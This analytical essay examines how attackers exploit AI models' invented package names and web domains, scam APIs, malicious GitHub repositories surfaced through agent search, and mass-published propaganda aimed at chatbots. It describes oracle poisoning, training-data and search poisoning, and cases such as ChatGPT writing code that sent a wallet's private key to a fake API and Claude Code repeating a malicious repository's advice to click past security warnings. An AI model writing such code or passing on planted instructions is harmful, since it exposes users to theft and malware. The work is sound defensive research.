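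The model trains on one batch of its own answers several times, then writes new ones. When a task stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the process continues. In one example, the probability of two invented names fell towards zero, while that of two names listed on PyPI rose to nearly one.

The team tested two open coding models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the smaller one, the share of invented names fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, and the average coding score rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%. In the larger one, the share fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the coding score also dropped, from 77.4% to 73.2%. The 40 test questions were reworded versions of the 20 tasks used in training, so the method might work less well on unfamiliar tasks.

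The method uses the package list as an oracle, a source that labels each name as valid or invented. Churilov notes that the method's designers recognised a weakness they call oracle poisoning, in which an attacker registers an invented name before the check and so changes its label from "invented" to "valid". Suppose a model tends to recommend the Nosuch reader. While the name is unregistered, training lowers its probability. If an attacker registers it and the developer then saves a new copy of the package list, the same training raises its probability, because the name now counts as valid.

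This would work only if the attacker registered the name before the developer saved the list, and if the model produced that name during training. Churilov found that people registered only about 1% of invented names within six months, so a developer would rarely run into this by chance, though a deliberate attacker could register more. An older list would contain fewer of these names, but with it the developer would also mistake recent real packages for inventions, an error that inflated some of Churilov's earlier counts. For models other than the two in the test, the risk depends on whether their developers use a similar check.

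### Why existence is weak evidence of legitimacy

Oracle poisoning exploits the assumption that any package that exists is legitimate, which many programmers also make when they check a name by hand. Raj and Sahu's August 2026 study of local coding models is the most direct evidence against this assumption. They gave a small model 300 programming requests, including 105 designed to provoke mistakes, and passed the failures to a larger model. Their detector looked up each package on PyPI and ran their classifier only on those that existed.

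The detector raised 179 flags, 90 of them for names already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that a simple lookup would have missed half of the invented names. Their figure is probably too high, because the detector also collected module names. For example, a program that uses Pillow, a popular image library, loads it as "PIL". The detector had a table for translating such names, but used it only when a name was missing from PyPI. PyPI has an old package called pil, so the detector could flag correct code.

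That name accounts for 36 of the 90 flags. Five others, including faiss and tabula, are also the correct module names of well-known packages. Together the six account for 54 flags, some of which may have come from good code.

Checking that a package exists is still poor protection for someone who types one of these names into an install command. The developer Tim Schipper looked up four of them on PyPI on 2 September 2026 and found a package for each (*Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, 2026). A programmer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs tabula-py, but the package called tabula formats tables as plain text and was last released in November 2012. The package called haystack searches a program's memory and dates from 2017. When a model suggests that name, the relevant package is probably haystack-ai, a toolkit for building applications with language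 models. The faiss package was last released in 2019.

These old packages seem harmless, and they are probably too old for anyone to have registered them to exploit language models. Raj and Sahu's classifier relied mostly on the number of maintainers and whether the package linked to GitHub, so it could easily mistake an abandoned project for a malicious one. But a training method that consults PyPI would still count tabula, the wrong package, as a valid answer to a question about PDF files and make the model more likely to repeat it.

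Download counts are not a reliable guide either. Durnas describes a confirmed malicious npm package that still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, possibly because old instructions and other packages kept referring to it.

Schipper also searched a month of coding-agent records and found 34 different packages in the agents' install commands. Only one was missing from the registries, a tool Schipper had written but never published. An early version of the search script had mistaken three ordinary English words for package names. All three turned out to exist in the registries, though one had no published version and no listed maintainer.

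## Web addresses that models invent and attackers register

Models invent web addresses as well as package names, and attackers can register some of these addresses too. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, named this attack by analogy with slopsquatting. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection against the attack and lists the relevant products in the report.

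Suppose a customer of Nosuch Bank asks a chatbot where to log in, and the chatbot gives an address the bank has never owned. If an attacker has bought the domain and put a copy of the bank's login page there, the attacker receives the password the customer types in. Unlike package names, domains cost money to register, but *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) reports prices as low as $1. A new domain also has no record of abuse, so filters that rely on past reports are likely to let it through.

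### Which part of an address an attacker can register

Suppose the bank's real domain is nosuchbank.example. (Nobody can register names ending in .example, which exist only for illustration.) A model could invent a rewards site for the bank in any of these ways:

| Invented part | Example | Who could create it | Share of dead addresses in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | nosuchbank.example/rewards | Only the bank | 49.7% |
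| Subdomain | rewards.nosuchbank.example | Only the bank | 39.5% |
| Domain | nosuchbank-rewards.example | Anyone | 10.8% |

A path is whatever follows the slash, and a subdomain is a label in front of the domain. The domain's owner controls both, so a customer who visits a path or subdomain that a model invented normally just gets an error. The hyphen in the last example makes it a separate domain, unconnected to the bank, which anyone can register if it isn't already taken.

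CircleID's *Phantom Squatting*, a commentary on the study by the computer scientist Nabil Benamar, illustrates the threat with an invented documentation page on a company's own domain, but no outsider could register that address.

### What the two models produced

Unit 42 built a system that researched 913 brands, from banks to gambling sites, and wrote 685,339 prompts about their services. The team gave these prompts to two unnamed models, released in April and June 2025, that were small, cheap versions of larger ones. The answers contained 2.1 million different addresses, of which 809,455, or 37.28%, did not work.

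Ordinary users would probably see a much lower share. The team designed its prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to accept a false premise. For example, asking for the address of the bank's rewards site implies that the bank has one. The team also discarded answers that contained no address or amounted to "I don't know." And because it counted each distinct address once, a correct login page that appeared in a thousand answers counted the same as an invented address that appeared in one.

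The April model did worse overall, with 44.6% of its addresses leading nowhere, compared with 27.5% for the June model. But a fifth of the June model's dead addresses had an invented domain, a much larger share than the April model's. The report's percentages imply about 53,000 addresses with invented domains from the June model and about 34,000 from the April model, so attackers had more to register from the June model.

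The team ran the prompts at three settings of temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most likely next token. The share of dead addresses was highest at the most random setting (43.1%), but it was still 34.6% at the most predictable setting, slightly above the middle setting's 32.5%. As with package names, many of the invented addresses seem to be the model's most likely answers.

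Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an earlier test with more natural questions. Netcraft, which also sells protection, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands. Of the 97 domains in the answers, 64 belonged to the right brand, 5 belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, inactive or parked (owned but without a real website). The 33 wrong domains are 34% of the distinct domains, not of the answers, so they don't support Netcraft's conclusion that a chatbot could send more than one in three users to the wrong site. If the models usually gave the right domain, far fewer users would be at risk.

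Answers to programming questions contain fewer invented domains. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) tested four older models and found that between 1.67% and 3.35% of the domains in their code were available to register or buy. Some of these were lapsed domains, not inventions. The models' lists overlapped by only 0.70% on average. Unit 42 stresses that different models invent the same domains, but it gives no overall figure. Both results could be right, since a prompt that names a bank gives every model the same word to build on, unlike a general coding question.

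### Addresses that were already malicious

Security databases had already flagged 13,229 of the 2.1 million addresses (0.61%) as malicious. About two-thirds of these were flagged for spreading malware and 16.2% for phishing, the theft of passwords and other details through fake sites. Unit 42 describes all of them as hallucinated, but the models may have recalled some from training. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) found that models from different companies reproduce many of the same known malicious domains, probably because the companies collected the same web pages.

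The effect of temperature also fits this explanation. The malicious share stayed close to 0.6% at all three settings, while the share of dead addresses varied by more than ten percentage points. If models had also invented the malicious addresses, one might expect those to become more common at the most random setting too.

### How many invented domains are free

Unit 42 says that its models produced about 250,000 domains that an attacker could register, but this seems inconsistent with its own classification of the dead addresses. Only about 87,630 of them had an unregistered domain, and because each address has only one domain, they should yield at most that many free domains. Unit 42 classified the remaining dead addresses as invented paths and subdomains on domains that already had owners.

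Perhaps the team classified addresses by their shape. One of its examples has "admin" in front of a domain that nobody had registered at the time. If the team counted this as an invented subdomain, many other addresses in that category could also have unregistered domains, and 250,000 might be correct. But then the 10.8% share for invented domains would be far too low.

The figure for paths is puzzling too. The team describes checking each address with a lookup in the domain name system, the internet's directory of domains. Such a lookup doesn't involve the path, so it couldn't have shown that half of the dead addresses had a bad path. The team may have used another check for these, but the report doesn't describe one. The number of free domains could be from tens of thousands to a quarter of a million.

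### What attackers registered

The team put the unregistered domains on a watchlist and monitored new registrations. On 8 March 2026, its models produced 13 addresses on an unregistered domain that resembled the online marketplace of a national postal service. Both models produced the domain, and it appeared at all three temperatures. On 31 March, 23 days later, an attacker registered it and put up a copy of the marketplace that stole card details and data from identity documents. Unit 42 noticed the registration the same day.

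The other postal case began on 18 February, when the models produced addresses on a domain ending in "post-app" in five of the six combinations of model and temperature. An attacker registered the domain 51 days later, on 10 April. The site copied the look of a national postal service, displayed a fake 4.8-star rating and offered a malicious Android app.

Two more cases involved sports betting brands. One person or group registered the two domains within 18 minutes of each other, 45 and 40 days after the models produced them, and aimed both sites at users in Bangladesh. In a fifth case, the models produced a domain resembling a European bank's, and someone registered it 35 days later, but the domain had had an earlier owner.

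In the sixth case the order was reversed, and an attacker registered the domain on 1 April 2025, 11 months before the models produced it. The domain resembled that of a large bank in the United Arab Emirates, and the attacker used it for nearly a year to steal login details from database administrators. The team examined it after noticing that someone was registering it again.

Unit 42 reports lead times of 18 to 51 days for its predictions, although none of the six cases it describes has an 18-day gap. These figures depend on when the team asked the models. Both models had been available since 2025 and would probably have produced the same names months earlier. If the team had asked about the postal marketplace in January, the gap would have been about two months longer, even with the attacker doing nothing differently. The lead times therefore show how much warning a defender with this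 watchlist would have had, rather than how long attackers take to act on a model's answer.

### Whether the attackers consulted a model

None of the six cases includes evidence that an attacker got the domain from a model. The postal marketplace comes closest. Files left on the server showed that the attacker had used an AI coding assistant, and session logs recorded it helping to copy the real shop, write the server code and build a control system that ran through the messaging app Telegram. Unit 42 concludes that the attacker arrived at the domain by the same mechanism as Unit 42's own models. But the log activity it reports is all about building the site, and it doesn't describe the attacker asking for a domain or the assistant suggesting one.

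People and models may simply find the same names obvious. People were adding ordinary words to brand names long before chatbots existed. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2017), Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues found 2.7 million domains of this kind for 268 well-known trademarks, about 10,000 per trademark. In 40% of them, the registrant had added a single word or similar element, and the additions tended to relate to the company's business. Lim and colleagues found brand names in about 36% of some 690,000 phishing domains, and the US Postal Service was the second most imitated brand, after Facebook. An attacker with a fake postal app could easily think of adding "app" to the name without a model's help.

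Some matches with the watchlist were therefore likely even if no attacker had used a chatbot. The list averaged roughly 100 to 270 names per brand, depending on which of the two totals is right. People also registered an estimated seven million or more domains in the 23 days before the fake marketplace appeared. This estimate is based on SC Media's *Cybercriminals invest millions in expired domains for illicit activities* (2026), which reports that people re-register about 65,000 lapsed domains a day, nearly a fifth of all new registrations.

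The UAE case supports this explanation. The attacker chose the domain on April 1, in the same month the April model came out and before the June model did. Unit 42 treats cases like this as people and models independently arriving at the same name.

The case also weakens the team's argument that its models invented the domains rather than learned them. The team argues that both models came out before anyone registered the malicious domains, but the UAE domain was registered before the June model came out. The European bank's domain had an earlier owner, who may have used it on pages that the models trained on, so the models could have learned it there.

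The team also doesn't report how many of the watched domains were registered. It removed a domain from the list if the new owner proved harmless, for example because the brand had bought it for protection, but doesn't say how often this happened. Churilov reported such a rate for package names, about 1% in six months. Without a rate for domains, readers can't tell whether the six cases are most of what the watchlist caught or a small selection from hundreds.

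Like Churilov's study, this one lacks a comparison group, such as names that join the same brands to common words but that the models did not produce. Even if attackers registered the names the models invented more often than these, that would not prove the attackers got them from models, because models learn from human writing and may be good at guessing what a person would choose.

The report also does not show that any victim reached the phishing site through a chatbot. It includes no visitor records, and attackers can send people to such a site by email or text message.

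How the attacker chose the domain makes no difference to a user who follows a model's answer to it. Unit 42 has good evidence that its models repeatedly produced certain unregistered domains and that criminals later owned some of them. Companies therefore have good reason to monitor the domains that models produce, even if few attackers are doing the same.

### Names on shared platforms

On some platforms, an outsider can claim part of an address without buying a domain. Netcraft found that the AI search engine Perplexity had answered a question about logging in to the bank Wells Fargo with a link to a fake page on Google's free website service. That page already existed, but models can also invent names on such platforms. A code repository's address on GitHub, for example, includes its owner's account name, and anyone can open an account under a name that isn't taken.

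In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues found in July 2026 that six models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of queries about ten repositories from 2025, compared with 0.9% for five famous older ones. The new repositories were probably missing from the models' training data. Six coding assistants fetched the wrong repository in 7 to 20 of 20 attempts. For agent skills, one assistant chose an unregistered name in 127 of 140 attempts, though the team had picked skills whose names were easy to get wrong. Web search largely fixed the repository problem. One coding assistant got 93.4% of repositories right when it searched first and 99.1% wrong when it didn't.

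### Whether these domains reach a training set

A phishing site can affect a later model only if its pages, or other pages that mention its address, end up in a training set. For the site's own pages to get there, a crawler must first collect them. In a public mailing list reply to Stegrell's *Mixture of questions* (2023), Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl explained that its crawler gets addresses from links on public pages and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that websites publish for crawlers. The number of pages it takes from a domain depends on the domain's harmonic centrality, which measures how closely links connect it to the rest of the web. The crawler also visits well-connected domains more often, according to Burns (2026) in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, so it is unlikely to collect a new phishing site that nobody links to.

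The site also has to be online when the crawler arrives. Lim and colleagues found that blocklists took a median of 16.3 days to detect domains registered for phishing, and that phishing domains stayed reachable for an average of 11.5 days after detection. A site that lasts only a few weeks can easily appear and disappear between two monthly crawls. The fake UAE bank site, which was in use for nearly a year, had a much better chance of being collected.

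Even then, the crawler may not get the phishing page. Unit 42 notes that attackers can show harmless content to automated visitors or put the real page behind a test that only people can pass. A login page also contains little text, so if a blocklist hasn't already excluded its address, a filter like Olmo 3's might remove it for being too short.

No published study appears to have checked whether phantom-squatting domains reach a training set. Unit 42 doesn't report looking for its domains in a crawl. The nearest evidence is from Lim and colleagues, who tested their classification by looking up 1,000 malicious domains in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They found no saved pages for 72.3% of the domains, error pages for 14.8% and malicious content for 12.9%. Common Crawl chooses pages differently, so its figures could be higher or lower, but the result suggests crawlers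 miss most such sites and save some.

The address itself can reach training data more easily, because people can paste it into public pages, as they do with invented package names. Filters are unlikely to remove an otherwise ordinary page that mentions it. The address could enter training data this way even before anyone registered the domain, and an attacker who registered it later would benefit from a mistake that training had reinforced.

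Part of this would be simple to check, because Common Crawl has a public index. Burns explains that anyone can use it to look up the pages Common Crawl has collected from a given domain. Finding mentions of the domain on other sites would require searching the crawled text itself. Unit 42 hides parts of the domain names in its report but offers the full names on request, so other researchers could run both searches.

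The team's dated records would also help to test later models, because they show which domains the April and June models produced before attackers registered them. If a newer model produced one of those domains much more often in reply to the same prompts, with no similar increase for watched domains that nobody had registered or written about, it might have learned the name from the web.

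## Fake programming interfaces written for the questions developers ask

An attacker who registers a name that a model invented is exploiting the model's wrong answer. An attacker can also start from the question, by finding something many people want that doesn't exist, publishing a page that seems to offer it, and waiting for a model to pass it on to users.

Programmers are good targets because they often ask AI models for code that uses an online service. Such code needs the service's programming interface, or API, which is a web address that accepts requests from other programs and usually comes with instructions for writing them. A programmer who runs code containing a fake API address sends data straight to the address's owner.

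### The Solana theft

The best-known case dates from November 2024 and involves Solana, a blockchain (a shared public ledger that records who owns a cryptocurrency). Pump.fun, a popular site for trading tokens on Solana, had no official trading API. As Chen, Saba and colleagues recount in *Scam2Prompt*, scammers set up a fake one and spread its documentation across GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, which developers use.

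A trader asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a particular token. The first script was for the wrong blockchain, and the second used a legitimate Solana library but left the trader to fill in the trading platform. When the trader added that the purchase had to go through Pump.fun, ChatGPT wrote code that sent the private key of the trader's wallet to the fake API. Anyone who has a wallet's private key can spend everything in it. The code had errors, and the trader needed several rounds of debugging with ChatGPT before it ran. Within 30 minutes, the wallet's entire balance of about $2,500 was gone.

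heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the theft, notes that the code openly showed the key going into the request, and that the trader had used a main wallet instead of a test one. An experienced developer would probably have stopped at that line, because legitimate services never ask for the key. With those services, users sign each transaction on their own computer and send only the signature. Legitimate companies did offer ways to trade on Pump.fun from a program, but they took more work, and the scammers' documentation closely matched the key terms in the trader's request.

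The trader reported the scammers' code repository to GitHub, which quickly removed it. But in August 2025, Chen and colleagues found the scam still running under a slightly different domain.

### What the dates allow

heise online blamed the theft on poisoned training data, and Chen and colleagues open their paper with it as an example of a model that absorbed malicious content. The dates make this unlikely. According to CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, the founder of the security firm Slowmist said that the fake API's domain was only two months old. The training data of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two of OpenAI's main models at the time, ended in October 2023, almost a year before the domain existed. The reports don't say which model the trader used, but even for a newer one, OpenAI would have had only two months to collect the pages, train on them and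 release the result.

CryptoSlate also added an editor's note that the trader's screenshot includes a "sources" section, which suggests that ChatGPT had run a web search. Live search is the most likely explanation. The model could have guessed the address, since it consists of ordinary words, but a guess wouldn't explain the sources. Chen and colleagues exclude search from their study, so the case they use to introduce the study probably falls outside its scope.

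It's less clear whether the scammers were targeting AI models at all. Scam Sniffer, another security firm, said a GitHub account had created several repositories in the preceding months to manipulate models. But the repositories would also have fooled developers who used an ordinary search engine.

### Turning scam pages into test questions

The experiment in *Scam2Prompt*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, is much more informative about training because the models answered without live search.

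The team began with two blocklists containing about 307,000 scam addresses. Most of the sites were gone, but 28,570 pages were still online and readable. A language model read the visible text of each page and wrote programming requests likely to lead another model to that page, producing about 265,000 requests in total. The team then gave these requests to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, whose training data ended between October 2023 and August 2024. The paper describes all four as 2024 models.

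Software extracted every web address from the resulting code and submitted each one to three detection services, including Google Safe Browsing. The team counted a program as malicious if any service flagged any address in it. This rule can produce false alarms, for example when scammers hijack an honest site and its owner later recovers it.

On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. Three of the models had also written the requests, and the rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94% depending on which model wrote the request and which wrote the code.

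Ordinary programmers would almost certainly see a lower rate, because every request in the test came from a scam page. All four models produced malicious code for 3,150 of the requests, and 1,991 of those requests included a known scam address or domain, which the models may simply have copied. Those 1,991 requests account for about 18% of all the malicious programs in the experiment.

### A benchmark made of failures

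Chen and colleagues built a benchmark from the 3,150 requests on which all four models had failed. They kept all 1,159 that mentioned no scam address and a random 400 of those that did. Three reviewers then removed 182 that weren't really requests for code, which left 1,377. About half concern cryptocurrency. The rest cover subjects such as online shopping, finance and collecting data from websites.

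The team then tested seven models released in 2025:

| Model | Malicious, share of all requests | Malicious, share of completed programs | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 37.8% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 44.1% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 45.6% | 45.9% | 0.2% |
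| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 47.9% | 0.9% |

These much higher figures aren't comparable to the earlier 4.24%, because the team built the benchmark only from requests that all four older models had failed on, which ruled out almost 99% of the original requests. The paper calls the results stress-test rates and warns against reading them as the rate that developers would meet in practice.

The benchmark also can't show directly whether models have improved. The older models have a failure rate of 100% on it because the team built it from requests that those models had failed. When the team ran GPT-4o on the same requests again about two months later, it failed on only 50%. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had updated the model in the meantime, but the selection could also explain part of the drop. If a model's answers vary between runs, it will have failed some of the chosen requests by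 chance, and it will do better the second time. All seven newer models failed on less than the 50% GPT-4o failed on in its second run. This hints at some progress, but GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because its own failures were used to choose the questions.

Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead comes from refusing 40% of the requests, including many that mentioned no scam address. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, Gemini produced malicious code 22.3% of the time and GPT-5 25.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

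*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, gives different figures for the same benchmark, 12.7% to 43.8% on 1,559 requests. These appear to describe an earlier version, since the benchmark had 1,559 requests before the reviewers removed 182.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun on models released in 2026. The nearest evidence is Churilov's finding that newer models invent package names about as often as the commercial models of 2024 did. But a company could fix either invented package names or scam addresses without fixing the other, so the current rate for scam addresses is unknown.

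### Whether the models learned the addresses

Since the models couldn't search, they must have either learned the malicious addresses in training or made them up. Chen and colleagues argue that the models learned them. Their main evidence is that all four older models produced the same 2,029 malicious domains, nearly 60% of the average model's total. These models come from three companies that collected their training data separately, so the team concludes that all three had collected the same scam pages.

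That's plausible, but models can also agree because a request leads them all to the same guess. The paper's worked example looks like a case of this. The request named a service that hides the origin of bitcoins, and the service's name was written as a web domain. All four models wrote code that contacted this domain or a subdomain of it. The team included the request in the benchmark because this domain differed from the domain of the scam page the team had started with. But a model could have produced the address without remembering anything, because the domain was already in the request. One of the newer models, Grok Code Fast 1, added a comment to its code saying that the address was assumed and that the user should check it against the service's documentation.

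The paper doesn't report how many of the requests name a service in this way. The models agreed much less on full addresses than on domains, and only 1,119 full addresses were common to all four. This suggests that they often made up the part after the domain, even where they had learned the domain.

Requests that mentioned no scam address led the models to 1,853 malicious domains, of which 1,105 were not on the team's original blocklists. The team reported still-active domains from this group to the maintainers of one blocklist, who confirmed 62 as scams and added them.

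The older models' training data ended by August 2024, so Chen and colleagues infer that these 62 sites had escaped detection for over a year. This follows only if the models had learned the addresses from that data. If a model guessed an address, a scammer could have registered it at any time, as happened with several domains on Unit 42's watchlist. Some domains may also have belonged to honest owners when crawlers collected the training data, and become malicious later.

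The evidence would be stronger if only models trained after a site went online produced its address, and the address was impossible to guess, such as a domain of random letters. The team instead compared overall failure rates by training date and found no clear pattern. For example, the training data of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash ended in the same month, but their rates were 12.9% and 44.4%.

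Some of these addresses probably came from training data, given how many scam pages are on the web. That wouldn't make them cases of deliberate data poisoning, because scammers publish pages to fool people, and crawlers collect them along with everything else. The paper has no evidence that anyone created the pages to influence a future model.

### Guardrails and search-based agents

AI companies often add guardrails, separate programs that screen requests and answers for harmful content. Chen and colleagues tested several of them on the benchmark. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails blocked none of the requests and caught at most 0.7% of any model's malicious programs, even though the team had added the use of scam sites to the tool's list of unsafe content. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the malicious programs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%.

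These results aren't very surprising, because code that contacts a scam API looks much like code that contacts a real one, and a guardrail that checks only the text can't identify who owns the address. The team recommends checking each address against blocklists before the user sees the code.

The team also gave GPT-4o a search tool and told it to check whether the addresses in its code were safe and to withhold the code if they weren't. The share of malicious answers fell from 50.0% to 29.4%. Because the test added the search tool and the instruction to check together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

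In some of the remaining failures, GPT-4o found nothing about an address and used it anyway. In others, it found pages that didn't clearly identify the scam, or found evidence and failed to act on it. A recent scam is especially hard to check by searching, because the scammers may have written most of the pages about it. In the Solana case, ChatGPT probably found the fake API through search.

### Repositories that agents find by searching

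A much larger operation, known as FakeGit, has also reached AI users through search. *AgentBaiting* (2026), a report by Island, which makes a secure browser for businesses, identified about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories created by about 6,600 accounts. More than 800 posed as agent skills or MCP servers, which are programs that connect an AI agent to an outside service such as email. Creation of AI-themed repositories peaked in April 2026.

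The repositories copy real projects, and some of the accounts imitate real developers, in one case with a username that differs by a single character. A reader who follows the instructions downloads and runs a file that installs malware, which steals passwords and takes over accounts where the victim is already logged in. Island also found more than 600 listings for these repositories in public catalogues of skills and MCP servers. Some catalogues reproduced the attacker's instructions, so an agent that looked for a second source could find the same text on a more reputable site.

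Island tested whether AI systems would find the repositories without being given a link. It asked Claude Code to find a free skill for a certain task and explain how to install it. Claude Code searched the web and opened two repositories, one harmless and one malicious. It recommended the harmless one but offered the malicious one as an alternative and repeated that repository's instructions, including the advice to click past any security warning. In other runs, Claude Code looked more closely at the malicious repository and refused to recommend it.

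Gemini and ChatGPT did worse when Island asked for a free MCP server for a large retailer. Gemini listed a malicious repository first. ChatGPT offered three options and called the same malicious repository the best place to start.

These tests show that the failure happens but not how often, because Island doesn't report how many requests it tried. Island also had a list of the malicious repositories, so it could choose requests that matched them. *Scam2Prompt* has a similar limitation, but it at least counts all the failures and successes.

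Island counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the campaign's repositories, but nobody knows how many of those downloads followed a recommendation from an AI system. Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* notes that not all of them led to infections. The attackers had been targeting human developers with fake repositories for years, and people look for skills and MCP servers too, so the AI-themed names don't prove that the attackers had agents in mind.

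### Pages written to win a recommendation

Businesses have a legitimate interest in whether chatbots mention them. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing and placing web pages so that AI systems will cite them, as companies have long done for search engines. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) notes that GEO can be harmless, but that people also use it to flood the web with false claims that seem to confirm one another.

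The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV demonstrated this in a consumer rights programme on 15 March 2026. At its request, an industry insider invented a fitness wristband and promoted it with GEO software bought openly on a Chinese shopping site. According to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), the wristband's advertised features included "quantum-entanglement sensors". The software produced more than ten fake articles, with reviews by made-up customers and experts.

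China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that a popular chatbot was soon recommending the wristband, and that several platforms were three days later. TechRepublic's *China Probe* adds that two chatbots ranked it among their top choices when asked for smart health bracelets. This result is more worrying than Germain's hot dog ranking because people do ask which wristband to buy, and plenty of honest pages answer them. However, CCTV didn't name the chatbots, so outsiders can't repeat the test, and the accounts don't include how often the chatbots left the wristband out.

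Germain's test has been informally repeated. In the interview with Scientific American, Germain mentions a second hoax page, about traffic police who are good at hula-hooping. The interviewer searched for the subject during the conversation and got an AI summary that presented the invented officers as real.

When Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a page claiming to have won a later hot dog contest, the AI system continued to name Germain as champion. Germain attributes this to the BBC article and several blog posts that had by then discussed the original claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. This is only one failed attempt, but it suggests that a planted page works best when it is the first on its subject, and that reports debunking a false claim can help keep it in AI answers.

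Criminals exploit the reputation of established sites. TechRadar's *Criminals and scammers are using hacked websites and expired domain names* describes casino recommendations hidden on a hacked website and on a site that once belonged to a youth coalition affiliated with the United Nations. When asked about casinos, ChatGPT cited another gambling page, on the former domain of a defunct arts charity. The BBC, CNN and Bloomberg had linked to the site when the charity ran it.

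Search companies have begun to respond. In May 2026 Google said that its spam policies also cover AI answers in its search engine, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*. The policy covers only Google's own search results, and Google still has to recognise the spam.

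The wristband test and the other search cases, including FakeGit, provide no evidence of an effect on training. Chatbots recommended the wristband within days, far too soon for a new model to have been trained on it. News reports still often call these tactics data poisoning. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, used the term for the wristband case, and the operator of the GEO software said on hidden camera that the industry was "basically poisoning" AI.

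Crawlers may since have collected some of these pages, as they collect the mass-published articles of propaganda networks. A later model that recognised the wristband's name could have learned it from news stories about the hoax. If the model recommended buying the wristband with live search off, that would be better evidence that the fake reviews were in its training data.

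## The Pravda network and mass-published propaganda

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, republishes so much material on so many subjects that some of it is bound to match what people ask chatbots about the war in Ukraine. The scammers behind the fake Solana interface, by contrast, wrote pages for one question that developers were likely to ask. Most of the evidence of the Pravda network's effect on chatbots comes from chatbots that were searching the web, although press reports often present the network as a proven case of training data poisoning.

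### What the network publishes

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Viginum's first report listed five sites, all aimed at European countries. A year later, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites under 182 addresses. Most target a country or language, and a few cover an organisation or politician, such as NATO or Emmanuel Macron.

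The sites publish nothing original. Software copies articles from Russian state media, such as RT and TASS, and from pro-Russian Telegram channels. It then translates and posts them, often on many of the sites at once. The translations contain telltale mistakes. For example, several sites spell BRICS, the group of countries, as "BRIKS", which is how the Russian spelling looks in Latin letters.

Nobody counted the articles that the Pravda network published in 2024. The figure of 3.6 million that news reports often give comes from an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. It picked ten of the network's sites at random and counted the articles each published in 48 hours in January or February 2025. The average was 213.4 articles per site, which it scaled up to more than 3.6 million a year for the whole network. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network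 has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) presented this annual rate as the total for 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a technical report on a language model whose developers exclude the network's domains, repeats the error.

The estimate is also very rough. One site, in Serbian, published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample. The site aimed at the United States, which wasn't in the sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The American Sunlight Project therefore thinks the real total is higher. But the number of distinct articles must be much lower, because the sites carry so many copies of the same ones. Extra copies add little to a training set if the developer removes duplicates.

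### Why researchers think the audience is machines

Hardly anyone reads the sites. The American Sunlight Project found that the US site had 955 visits in December 2024, which lasted 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. Its 12 working accounts on X had about 24 followers each, and they all followed one another.

The sites are also unpleasant to use, with no search function, scrolling that sometimes fails, and pictures that overlap the text. The American Sunlight Project reasoned that operators who wanted human readers would have fixed these problems and advertised. The operators had, however, set up the sites to rank well in search engines. The group concluded that the most likely audience was search engine crawlers and the programs that collect text for AI models. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for placing content where large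 language models will absorb it, to make them repeat a certain view.

The American Sunlight Project infers this intent from the sites' design and lack of readers. It cites no document or statement from the operators, and it describes two other motives that could apply at the same time. The operators may want to saturate the internet so that the material reaches people and reference sites by chance. They may also want readers to see the same claim in several places, because repetition makes a claim seem more believable.

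The American Sunlight Project supports its argument partly with timing, dating the network's creation to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. But NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and a footnote in the American Sunlight Project's report also says early 2022. The dates may refer to different parts of the operation, since the Pravda sites belong to a larger group that Viginum calls Portal Kombat. Either way, mass reposting of propaganda is an old practice that can be explained without chatbots.

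The bad design would also make sense if the operators were paid for volume and didn't care who read the result. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

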